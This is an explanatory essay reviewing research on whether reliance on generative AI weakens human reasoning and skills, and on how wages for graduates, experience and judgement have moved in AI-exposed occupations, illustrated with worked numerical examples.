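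Some trials therefore test tools built to prompt thinking. The results are better, though mostly for learning a subject. Riva and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 194 physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. In another study, ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, a gain that remained a week later. American Science's *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason* describes Macro Buddy, a chatbot that guides students through their own reasoning. Students who used it earned higher exam scores than students who worked alone, but they also discussed the problems with classmates, which could account for the whole gain.

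*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the ability that the popular argument is about. Over a semester of statistics, students had to think about a problem, discuss it with ChatGPT, and then report how their thinking had changed. They got better at statistics, but their scores on a standard test of critical thinking did not improve. The pilot had only 14 students and no comparison group, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Most students also used ChatGPT to confirm their answers and seldom argued with it.

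Even if such tools work, people have to choose them. Riva and colleagues cite an experiment in which added obstacles made people rely less on an AI's recommendations but also like the system less. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers train chatbots largely on what users prefer in the moment, which rewards a quick answer even when a hint would help more. Schools can require students to use a tutor that withholds answers, but adults at work usually choose their own tools.

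### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) looked at whether people keep thinking while the AI is still there. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had rigged to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

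In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71 per cent when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. They were more confident than people without it. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting a machine's answer without examining it. In offloading, by contrast, the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

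On these figures, however, surrendering to the chatbot raised people's average scores. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it averaged roughly 51 per cent, five points more than people without it. If they relied in the same way on a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would average about 69 per cent. Someone who stops checking a good machine may therefore be making a sensible choice, which makes it harder to persuade her to keep checking.

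When Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right, the share of wrong AI advice that they rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent. Few real decisions come with such quick feedback, and a small investor may wait years to find out that she had bad advice. Participants who enjoy hard thinking, and those who did well on a short intelligence test, were also better at resisting wrong answers. Good thinkers therefore kept an advantage, but the experiment measured how people behave with AI and did not test whether using it had weakened their thinking.

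### Surveys and a study of brain activity

Surveys cover more ordinary use but cannot separate cause from effect. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. According to Zahra and colleagues, the survey also found that people's remaining thinking had shifted from producing material to checking it, combining it and overseeing the task. That roughly fits the popular argument. But the workers were describing their own thinking, and someone who checks less because the tool is reliable may not be thinking any worse.

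Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, apparently because they offloaded more of their thinking. The journal has since published a correction to the paper. The causation could also run the other way, with people who dislike hard thinking turning to AI more often. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking did consult the chatbot less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares successive cohorts of people developing elite-level skills and finds that newer cohorts practise in a style that resembles working with AI, but it does not establish that AI caused the change.

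In the study that got the most attention, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Those with ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions and had more trouble remembering what they had written. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which the researchers swapped the tools. Liu and colleagues list it among studies with small samples. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticise the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results, and call for a more cautious reading.

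A simpler problem is that people naturally use their brains less while software writes their essays, just as they use their legs less in a lift than on the stairs. To show lasting harm, researchers would have to find that people who had used the software later wrote worse than similar people who never had it. The experiments on pupils and programmers made this kind of comparison.

### Never learning a skill and losing one

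Those experiments tested people who were learning something new or practising something half-learned. Riva and colleagues report the terms *never-skilling*, for failing to acquire an ability during training, and *deskilling*, for losing an ability one already has.

The evidence of deskilling is weaker. Riva and colleagues describe a study of doctors who began routinely using an AI system to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Afterwards, the share of examinations without the AI in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so something else may explain the fall, such as a change in which patients the doctors examined without it. The system was also not a language model. Denton and colleagues mention a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss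 of expertise. They add that people need this same expertise to supervise the AI.

Riva and colleagues report that, in a field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, three months of AI help improved the drafts of junior lawyers more than those of senior ones. On a later task without AI, however, the benefit of having used it was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors had gained nothing on average. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a similar pattern among students fixing code. Those who already understood the problem asked the AI specific questions and did well, while those who didn't followed its unproductive suggestions.

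The support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues are an exception. They kept part of their gains when the AI system broke down, so they had learned something from its suggestions. But they were learning a fairly narrow job, used the system all day on similar problems, and could see at once whether a customer was satisfied, whereas lawyers often wait years to learn whether a clause was a mistake.

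Current evidence suggests that people who already have good judgment can use AI for at least some months without losing it, while beginners who ask AI for answers learn less. Nobody has yet tracked either group over several years.

### When fewer people can think well

If many beginners never acquire good judgement, it may become more expensive because it is rare. In a simple example, 100 engineers can reliably check AI-written safety reports, and each checks ten a week. Checking the report that most needs it is worth £200 to its owner, and checking each further report is worth 10p less, so checking the thousandth is worth about £100. For all the engineers to have enough work, the price of a check must be about £100, and each engineer earns about £1,000 a week.

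If the next generation leans on AI as students and only 60 of them learn to do the checks, they can check 600 reports a week. The price rises to £140, and each engineer earns £1,400, which is 40 per cent more than before. But 400 reports a week go unchecked, and those checks were worth £48,000 to the reports' owners. The engineers' total earnings also fall, from £100,000 a week to £84,000. In this case the popular prediction about pay comes true because society has become worse at thinking, much as bread costs more after a bad harvest.

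The price of an engineer's check still cannot rise above what a program would cost for an equally good one. If AI-written reports contain fewer errors, owners will also pay less to have them checked, and a shortage of engineers may not raise the price.

High pay should also attract more people to learn the skill properly, which would bring pay back down. But this requires students to know when they are failing to learn it, and the pupils in Bastani and colleagues' study did not notice. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a model in which people build up a stock of AI-assisted work that they could not reproduce, check or correct themselves. They can reduce this stock by practicing without AI, but while the AI works, neither they nor their employers have much reason to check how large it is. The better-paid engineers in the example would therefore be mostly people who learned before AI, or whose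 teachers made them learn without it.

### How juniors become judges

People have usually been paid for the work that builds their judgement. A junior lawyer drafts routine contracts, a senior one corrects them, and after some years the junior can tell a dangerous clause from a harmless one. The client pays for the drafts, so the training costs the firm little. Once AI can write the drafts, the firm has to pay for the training itself.

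Suppose that for three years a junior costs her firm £40,000 a year more than she contributes, or £120,000 in all. For the next ten years she would bring in £30,000 a year more than her pay, or £300,000, so the training is well worth its cost. But a rival firm that trained nobody can offer her £25,000 a year more. If her own firm matches the offer, it keeps only £5,000 a year and recovers £50,000 of the £120,000 it spent. Each firm therefore does better to use AI and hire seniors from other firms, until there are none left to hire. The number of young workers has fallen in some of the jobs most exposed to AI, which would be an early sign of this if AI is the cause.

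Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a formal model by Ide (2025) in which firms that automate entry-level tasks can slow long-run growth, because beginners no longer pick up tacit knowledge by working beside experts.

The junior in the example gains most from the training, so she could pay for it by accepting very low wages for three years. That would suit people whose families can support them. Professions could also require practice without AI. Bastani and colleagues note that America's aviation regulator advised pilots to rely less on autopilot to keep the skills they need when it fails. Firms might also replace some of the lost experience with simulated cases and an AI tutor, which could show beginners more unusual cases in a year than they used to see in five. The trials of good tutors make this plausible, but they covered school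 and university subjects over short periods, and the patent lawyers' juniors learned little from ordinary AI help.

### Knowledge that nobody pays for

Acemoglu and colleagues' own model is about shared knowledge. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how pensions and shares work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one saver's debts and tolerance for risk. A good decision needs both. When people study their own case, they also learn something general, and a little of it reaches everyone else through conversation, teaching or writing. They get nothing in return for what others learn, so they ignore that benefit when deciding how hard to think.

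In the model, AI gives accurate advice on the particular case. People then need less effort of their own, so they put in less and add less to the general knowledge that the AI's advice also depends on. Each person makes better decisions at first, but general knowledge can eventually disappear, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how it happens. Suppose general knowledge starts at 100. A tenth of it goes out of date each year, and if people study their own cases they add 10 a year, which keeps it at 100. Someone who studies her case makes a decision worth as much as the stock of general knowledge, minus 30 for her effort. Someone who relies on AI avoids that effort but gets only a share of the stock's value, which depends on how good the AI is.

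| Share of the value that AI advice provides | General knowledge must exceed this for people to keep studying | What happens if it starts at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | People study, and it stays at 100 |
| 50% | 60 | People study, and it stays at 100 unless a shock takes it below 60 |
| 80% | 150 | People stop studying, and it falls towards zero |

With the best AI, people are better off at first, because they get a decision worth 80 without effort, instead of one worth 100 that takes 30 units of effort. After two years, general knowledge has fallen to 81 and the AI's advice is worth about 65, less than the 70 people had before. After ten years, the advice is worth about 28. No individual can stop this decline by studying, because one person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to matter.

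The example also shows why the MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper describes a two-phase policy, with a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Suppose knowledge has dropped to 40. Allowing only the weaker AI would not help, because people need 60 before they will study alongside it. Without any AI they need only 30, so they start studying again, and after four years knowledge is above 60 and the weaker AI can safely return. A government would then have to keep AI advice worse than it could be, including advice on illness, which would be hard to defend to a patient. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help, and these don't require making AI advice worse.

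Acemoglu and colleagues point to falling activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and to fewer people reading and writing Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. These declines are consistent with the start of the process but do not show a collapse, because programmers may be sharing what they know elsewhere or may no longer need to share it.

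*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. In the simplified version, everybody stops studying at once. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the original model also treats people as alike and leaves out overlapping generations, so nobody older is there to pass knowledge on. If a third of people kept studying because they enjoyed it, knowledge in the simplified version would settle at 33 instead of vanishing, but AI advice would then be worth about 27, far below the 70 that people started with.

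The model's assumption about AI also looks weaker now. In the basic version, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let it add some, knowledge falls to a low level instead of to zero. AI systems have since contributed new results in mathematics. If they can do the same in other fields, general knowledge may keep growing even while fewer people understand it.

If they can't, the model predicts that thinking for yourself becomes less rewarding as other people stop thinking. The engineers' situation is different because they sell their checks, so their pay rises when there are fewer of them. In the model, a person's effort is useful partly because of what others have learned and shared. In the simplified version with the best AI, studying her own case adds 20 to the value of her decision when general knowledge is at 100, but only 10 when it has fallen to 50.

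## What employers ask for and what they pay for

The popular argument ends with the prediction that people who think well will earn more, which is a much broader claim than the engineers' case. Employers say they want such people, but pay records are less encouraging, especially for beginners.

### What employers say they want

IBM (2026), which sells AI systems and advice on using them, surveyed 1,500 personnel chiefs and 8,800 employees around the world between April and June. Of the personnel chiefs, 71 per cent named the ability to supervise, validate and override AI output as the workforce's most essential skill, while 29 per cent of employees ranked judgement as important. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because they are about different things and an employee who spends the day correcting a chatbot might not call that judgement. The two groups were closer on critical thinking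 and problem framing, which 57 per cent of personnel chiefs and 49 per cent of employees placed among the skills that matter most.

Other surveys had similar results. SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, reports that critical thinking is an important priority for the next five years at 56 per cent of organisations, and judgement and decision-making at 45 per cent. An earlier IBM report cites a World Economic Forum prediction that 44 per cent of workers' skills would be disrupted between 2023 and 2028. That forecast doesn't support either side, because a skill can be disrupted by losing value as well as by gaining it.

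Such answers are weak evidence about pay, because employers pay extra for an essential skill only if it is also scarce. Employers can also say that a skill matters without paying for it. In a webinar for the CHRO Association, a body for personnel chiefs, IBM's personnel chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that firms that praise continuous learning too often fail to pay and promote people for it. IBM has decided to link salaries and share awards to whether employees master new skills. Executives may also overrate what they do for their staff. In another IBM survey, reported by IT-Online, 81 per cent of executives said employees get rewards for building AI skills, while 43 per cent of employees said their employer provides no AI training.

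Employers may even get the judgement they want without paying for it. In the 2026 survey, 80 per cent of personnel chiefs believed AI creates "invisible" work, such as validating recommendations and fixing mistakes. Among employees, 42 per cent said AI increases their work or that their work goes unrecognised, and 43 per cent said they get the blame when something goes wrong with AI. An employee who takes on this checking for no extra pay is supplying the skill that personnel chiefs rank first.

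### Pay in the jobs most exposed to AI

Economists usually look for AI's effects by comparing occupations by their *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or is doing. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) measures exposure as the share of tasks that a language model could perform or speed up. It tracks pay in 431 American occupations, in industries such as finance and professional services, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It compares an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure, which is more exposed than nine in ten, with one at the 10th.

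By 2025, median hourly pay in the more exposed occupation had fallen 4.9 per cent relative to the other. The gap was larger for new jobs, where pay tends to change first. By mid-2026, advertised pay was 8.7 per cent lower and starting pay 10.8 per cent lower, although the company that supplied the starting-pay figures estimates them partly from job titles and other details. All these falls are relative, so pay in an exposed occupation may have risen, but more slowly than elsewhere.

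Exposed occupations include much analytical, writing and advisory work. If easy access to answers had made the remaining human judgement more valuable, pay in these occupations should have risen, at least for senior people. Azar and colleagues found that pay fell by about 7.5 per cent for junior positions and 3.2 per cent for mid-level ones, with no clear change for senior ones. It fell for junior staff over 40 as well as for those in their twenties, so the fall depended on position in the firm and not only on age.

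Lower pay does not prove that the work is worth less. Azar and colleagues also found that the rate at which workers in exposed occupations moved straight to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, with no detectable change in total employment. Pay also had less influence than before on whether these workers left. Azar and colleagues infer that employers have gained power over wages. Suppose AI raises the value of a consultant's work from £100 an hour to £120, but the number of rival firms bidding for her falls from three to one. She might then accept £55 an hour instead of £60, even though her thinking contributes more to output.

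### Why the graduate premium is shrinking

The same three economists measured the *college wage premium*, the extra hourly pay of American workers with at least a bachelor's degree. The premium was 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026, according to their summary, which is reproduced in *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. These numbers are differences between logarithms of pay. Converted to percentages (e^0.626 ≈ 1.87, e^0.575 ≈ 1.78), they mean that graduates earned about 87 per cent more than other workers in 2022 and about 78 per cent more in 2026.

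Graduates' pay premium was about 51 per cent in 1979 and is now back at its mid-1990s level, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026). After inflation, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2 per cent over the four years, while other workers' pay rose by about 3.3 per cent.

AI seems to account for less than a third of this fall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average graduate's occupation had an exposure to AI of 0.473 in 2022, 0.171 higher than the average non-graduate's 0.302. By 2026, going from no exposure to full exposure was associated with a fall of 0.086 in the logarithm of pay. Multiplying 0.171 by 0.086 gives 0.015, or 29 per cent of the total fall of 0.051, close to the economists' figure of 28 per cent. They call the relationship noncausal, and the Marginal Revolution post says, "I do not see AI as driving these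 changes".

The premium also has older reasons to fall. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium* for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, explains that it rose substantially in the 1980s and 1990s and then stagnated as demand for graduates slowed. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (2025), from the San Francisco Fed, found it largely unchanged from the early 2000s to 2023. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, suggest that the premium stagnated because new technologies need skilled workers at first and fewer of them as they age, and new ones arrived more slowly in the 2000s. In their model, the premium starts to fall in the 2010s, before generative AI existed. If AI followed the same pattern, it would raise demand for skilled people in its early years, but so far demand for graduates has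 fallen relative to demand for other workers.

### Schooling and experience

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) separates two things employers pay for, codified knowledge and the judgement that comes with practice. It uses years of schooling as a rough measure of the first and years since leaving school as a rough measure of the second. It compares the most exposed quarter of American occupations with the least exposed quarter from 2018 to June 2026.

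Before ChatGPT's release, each year of schooling added about 7.5 log points to pay in exposed occupations (one log point is roughly 1 per cent). After the release, the gain per year fell by 0.55 log points relative to the change in less exposed occupations. Over four years of college, that would shrink a graduate's pay advantage from about 35 to 32 per cent.

In their theory, this happens because a machine gives everyone the same additional codified knowledge. Suppose pay is proportional to the codified knowledge a worker can draw on, and one worker has 60 units from her studies while another has 40, so the first earns 50 per cent more. If a chatbot gives each of them another 100 units, they have 160 and 140, and the first earns only 14 per cent more, although she is no worse at her job.

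The value of an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into a career, stayed about the same for those with fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 log points for those with twenty-five. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think people gain judgement fastest in their early years, while some of what older workers know is routines that the new technology has made obsolete. If so, practical judgement is already gaining value in one part of the labour market.

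But a higher return to early experience means only that the pay gap between a worker with three years of experience and one with four has grown. That can happen because the more experienced worker earns more or because the less experienced one earns less. The study sets aside changes in the overall level of pay, so its results don't show which happened. The fall in junior pay that Azar and colleagues found fits the second explanation better.

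Davis's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a Dallas Fed analysis from February 2026, also links pay for experience to tacit knowledge. Davis found no overall relationship across 205 American occupations between AI exposure and pay growth since late 2022. Davis then calculated each occupation's *experience premium*, the percentage by which experienced workers earn more than beginners. It is less than 10 per cent for fast-food cooks, 40 per cent for the median occupation and more than 100 per cent for lawyers and credit analysts. Davis takes a high premium as a sign that the job depends on tacit knowledge.

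In occupations where experience earned no extra pay, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with pay growth 0.28 percentage points lower. The difference was negligible in occupations with the median experience premium, and pay growth was about 0.2 points higher in those with premiums near the top of the range. This is the pattern we would expect for people with hard-won judgement if the popular argument were right. But the effect is small, since an extra 0.2 points a year would raise pay by about 0.6 per cent after three years. Experience can also raise pay for reasons other than judgement, such as a lawyer's list of clients.

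Davis also reports that average weekly pay in the most exposed tenth of industries rose by 8.5 per cent from late 2022, compared with 7.5 per cent nationally, while employment in those industries fell by 1 per cent. When firms stop hiring beginners, average pay can rise even if nobody gets a pay rise. For example, a firm with ten senior staff on £2,000 a week and ten juniors on £1,000 pays an average of £1,500. If five juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises to £1,667.

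### Fewer first jobs

Firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees up to June 2026. From November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The exposed group is therefore 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace with the other. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

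Most of the shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Young people lost ground mainly in occupations where workers use AI to do tasks for them. Where workers use it mainly to complement their own efforts, employment was flat or rose, especially for experienced staff. Employment of experienced workers also grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. These findings fit the popular argument if experience brings judgement, but the benefit was more jobs and not higher salaries, since base pay in the payroll records barely changed.

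Azar and colleagues found the reverse, with lower pay and no detectable change in employment. The results differ partly because the two groups measured different things. Starting pay can fall while the salaries of existing staff hold steady, and job losses among people under 26 may not show up in a total for all ages. In both studies, beginners did worst.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent among new graduates whose subjects are most exposed to AI, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026, which put recent graduates' unemployment at about 5.6 per cent and their underemployment, meaning work in jobs that do not normally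 need a degree, at about 42 per cent. Neither figure separates exposed graduates from others. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates. This finding and the Census Bureau paper's can both be true, because unemployment can stay steady while graduates take worse jobs.

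### Causes other than AI

Many of these comparisons date AI's effects from ChatGPT's release, but Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that workers' risk of claiming unemployment insurance in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before the release, and then levelled off. The risk moved with American interest rates, which rose sharply that year. When they allowed for interest rates, ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. Graduates from 2021 onwards also entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and this decline too began before the release.

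Azar and colleagues try to rule out this explanation by comparing occupations within the same industry and year, so that a downturn affecting a whole industry cancels out. They also control for how easily people can do each job from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the shortfall in young people's jobs kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But they concede that occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, and that the gap narrows when they control for education and is smaller in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

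In Britain, the timing is even stronger evidence against AI as the cause. Smith (2026) reports in *The AI wage premium hit 62%, and pay growth in AI-exposed jobs* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found pay in exposed occupations had fallen behind there too, but that this began around 2019. The Centre suggests that weak productivity growth and a rising legal minimum wage caused it. A higher minimum can produce this pattern without any AI. If it lifts a cleaner's pay from £9 to £12 an hour while an analyst's rises from £18 to £21, the analyst goes from earning 100 per cent more than the cleaner to earning 75 per cent more.

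The British and American data also differ on which workers lose out. In Britain, the best-paid quarter of workers in exposed occupations fell behind most. In the United States, the asset manager Apollo compared 321 occupations by how much people actually use Claude in them and found the opposite. Pay growth slowed most for the lowest-paid quarter, and the top quarter showed no significant effect, according to Smith. If AI were devaluing expert answers and rewarding judgement in the same way everywhere, the two countries should look more alike.

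Other research finds little effect. Frank and colleagues cite a Danish study that found no measurable effect on earnings, even though nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported them, and an American study that found small pay rises in occupations with more AI use. In their own data, graduates whose courses covered more of the material that language models can handle found their first jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, and earned more if they went into occupations highly exposed to these models. We would not expect this if knowledge had lost its value.

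### Skills in job descriptions and advertisements

Besides pay, researchers can study what jobs require. In *Becoming The Man Without Qualities*, Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) used O*NET, an American database that rates about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge for each occupation, scoring both how important each one is to the job and the level the job demands. They multiplied the two scores and compared the results for 2011 and 2025. They measured each capability's exposure to AI in two ways, by language models' results on related tests and by the number of research papers and news items linking it to AI.

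Within an occupation, requirements tended to rise for the more exposed capabilities. An increase of 0.25 in exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with an increase of 0.5 percentage points in the requirement. But occupations that were more exposed overall came to require less in total, and the same increase in exposure went with a fall of 3.5 points on the first measure and 6.5 on the second. Cantarella and colleagues conclude that exposed jobs are becoming more specialised, requiring more of a few capabilities but a narrower range overall.

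If the popular argument is right, critical thinking and judgement should be among the few skills that rise. When AI exposure was measured from papers and news, its link with demand for both was close to zero or negative. That measure is crude, since it ranks physical stamina as the human capability most exposed to AI. The measure based on test results more believably ranks deductive reasoning first, and with that measure the negative pattern for critical thinking and judgement did not fully hold. Most of the fourteen years also came before ChatGPT, and some of the 2025 ratings date from earlier years because O*NET does not update every occupation each year. The study therefore gives little evidence that jobs now require more critical thinking, but it does not rule this out.

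Job advertisements link skills to pay more directly. In *New Skills, Higher Pay*, Koll, Li and Tavares (2026) analysed more than 53 million American advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that stated a salary. They counted a skill as new if less than 1 per cent of all the advertisements mentioning it dated from 2010 or 2011, a definition that includes ChatGPT and TikTok but excludes Microsoft Office. They then compared advertisements for the same occupation in the same industry, county and year.

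Advertisements that asked for at least one new skill offered about 4.4 per cent more pay, or 2.3 per cent more in the strictest comparison, and those that asked for four or more offered about 10 per cent more. Skills for building AI tools added about 9 per cent and skills for using them about 4 per cent, as one would expect if pay follows scarcity, because far more people can learn to use a chatbot than to build one. Smith cites a much larger premium of 62 per cent for jobs that name AI skills, a figure from the consultancy PwC. Much of that probably reflects differences between the jobs themselves, which Koll and colleagues' closer comparison removes.

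Employers wanted critical thinking long before 2010, so it could not count as a new skill. The extra pay that Koll and colleagues found went mostly to people with specific, recent technical knowledge in computing and data analysis that few others yet had. During the same period, many writers were advising people to learn how to think.

### The longer record

Computers and the internet made information easy to get well before language models did, so earlier decades offer a partial precedent. Koll and colleagues cite research by David Deming and Lisa Kahn, who found in 2018 that employers ask for different skills even within narrowly defined occupations, and that these demands are correlated with higher pay and more successful firms. The correlation doesn't show that the skills cause the success, because prosperous firms may simply ask for more skills of every kind.

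Deming found in earlier work that between 1980 and 2012, the share of American workers in jobs that involve a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points, while the share in jobs that need mathematics but little contact with people shrank. The return to social skills was also higher in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. These findings fit Gilman's emphasis on negotiation and trust better than the idea that reasoning alone will pay.

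Two other economists, Gonzalo Castex and Evgenia Dechter, came closest to measuring what employers pay for reasoning. They compared two generations of young Americans, one working in the 1980s and the other in the 2000s, who had taken an ability test covering mathematics and reading. Test scores had a 30 to 50 per cent larger effect on pay for the earlier generation, while the return to formal education was higher for the later one. Measured cognitive ability therefore lost some of its value in the job market during the years when information became easier to get. Cantarella and colleagues cite related work showing that after the technology slump around 2000, highly skilled workers increasingly took jobs lower down the occupational ladder.

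### Pricing reasoning itself

None of the recent pay data includes a test of how well people think. Researchers use degrees, experience and exposure as stand-ins, and the pay for each can move in a different direction from the pay for reasoning. In Brazil, for example, *Why is the College Premium Falling* (Guanziroli, Jou and Rache, 2026) found that graduates' pay advantage fell while the return to skill rose by 24 per cent over 16 years. More and more graduates came from newer, lower-ranked universities, which lowered the average graduate's skill.

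A similar confusion could affect the American figures. Suppose graduates have expert knowledge, other workers do not, and half of each group reason well. The table shows invented salaries in thousands of pounds.

| | Neither | Reasoning only | Knowledge only | Both | Graduates' average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 33 | 40 | 47 | 38% |
| Reasoning gains value on its own | 30 | 40 | 34 | 50 | 20% |
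| Reasoning gains value only with knowledge | 30 | 33 | 36 | 54 | 43% |
| Machines replace both | 30 | 31 | 33 | 34 | 10% |

The graduates' lead falls both in the second row, where the popular claim is completely right, and in the last row, where it is completely wrong, so a falling college premium can't settle the question. Comparing senior and junior pay can't settle it either, because a senior employee has knowledge, contacts and a record as well as judgement. A job's exposure to language models doesn't show which people in it reason well.

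To tell the rows apart, researchers would have to compare workers' test results with their pay. Each year they could give a new random sample two tests, one of reasoning about unfamiliar material and one of knowledge in the worker's own field, and link the results to tax or payroll records. A third test could ask people to find errors planted in an AI system's answers, since solving puzzles and checking a chatbot's work may take different kinds of reasoning. If pay among comparable workers varies by a standard deviation of about 50 per cent, a sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate each year's return to reasoning to within about one percentage point, and so to tell a rise from 8 to 10 per cent apart from chance. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already tests adults' literacy, numeracy and problem-solving and records their earnings, but only about once a decade, and its latest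 round ended in 2023.

Such a survey would show what good reasoners earn, but not whether employers can recognise them. An experiment could test this by giving every job applicant a reasoning test and showing employers the scores of a randomly chosen half. If good reasoners received better offers only when employers could see their scores, it would mean that employers value reasoning but have trouble recognising it.
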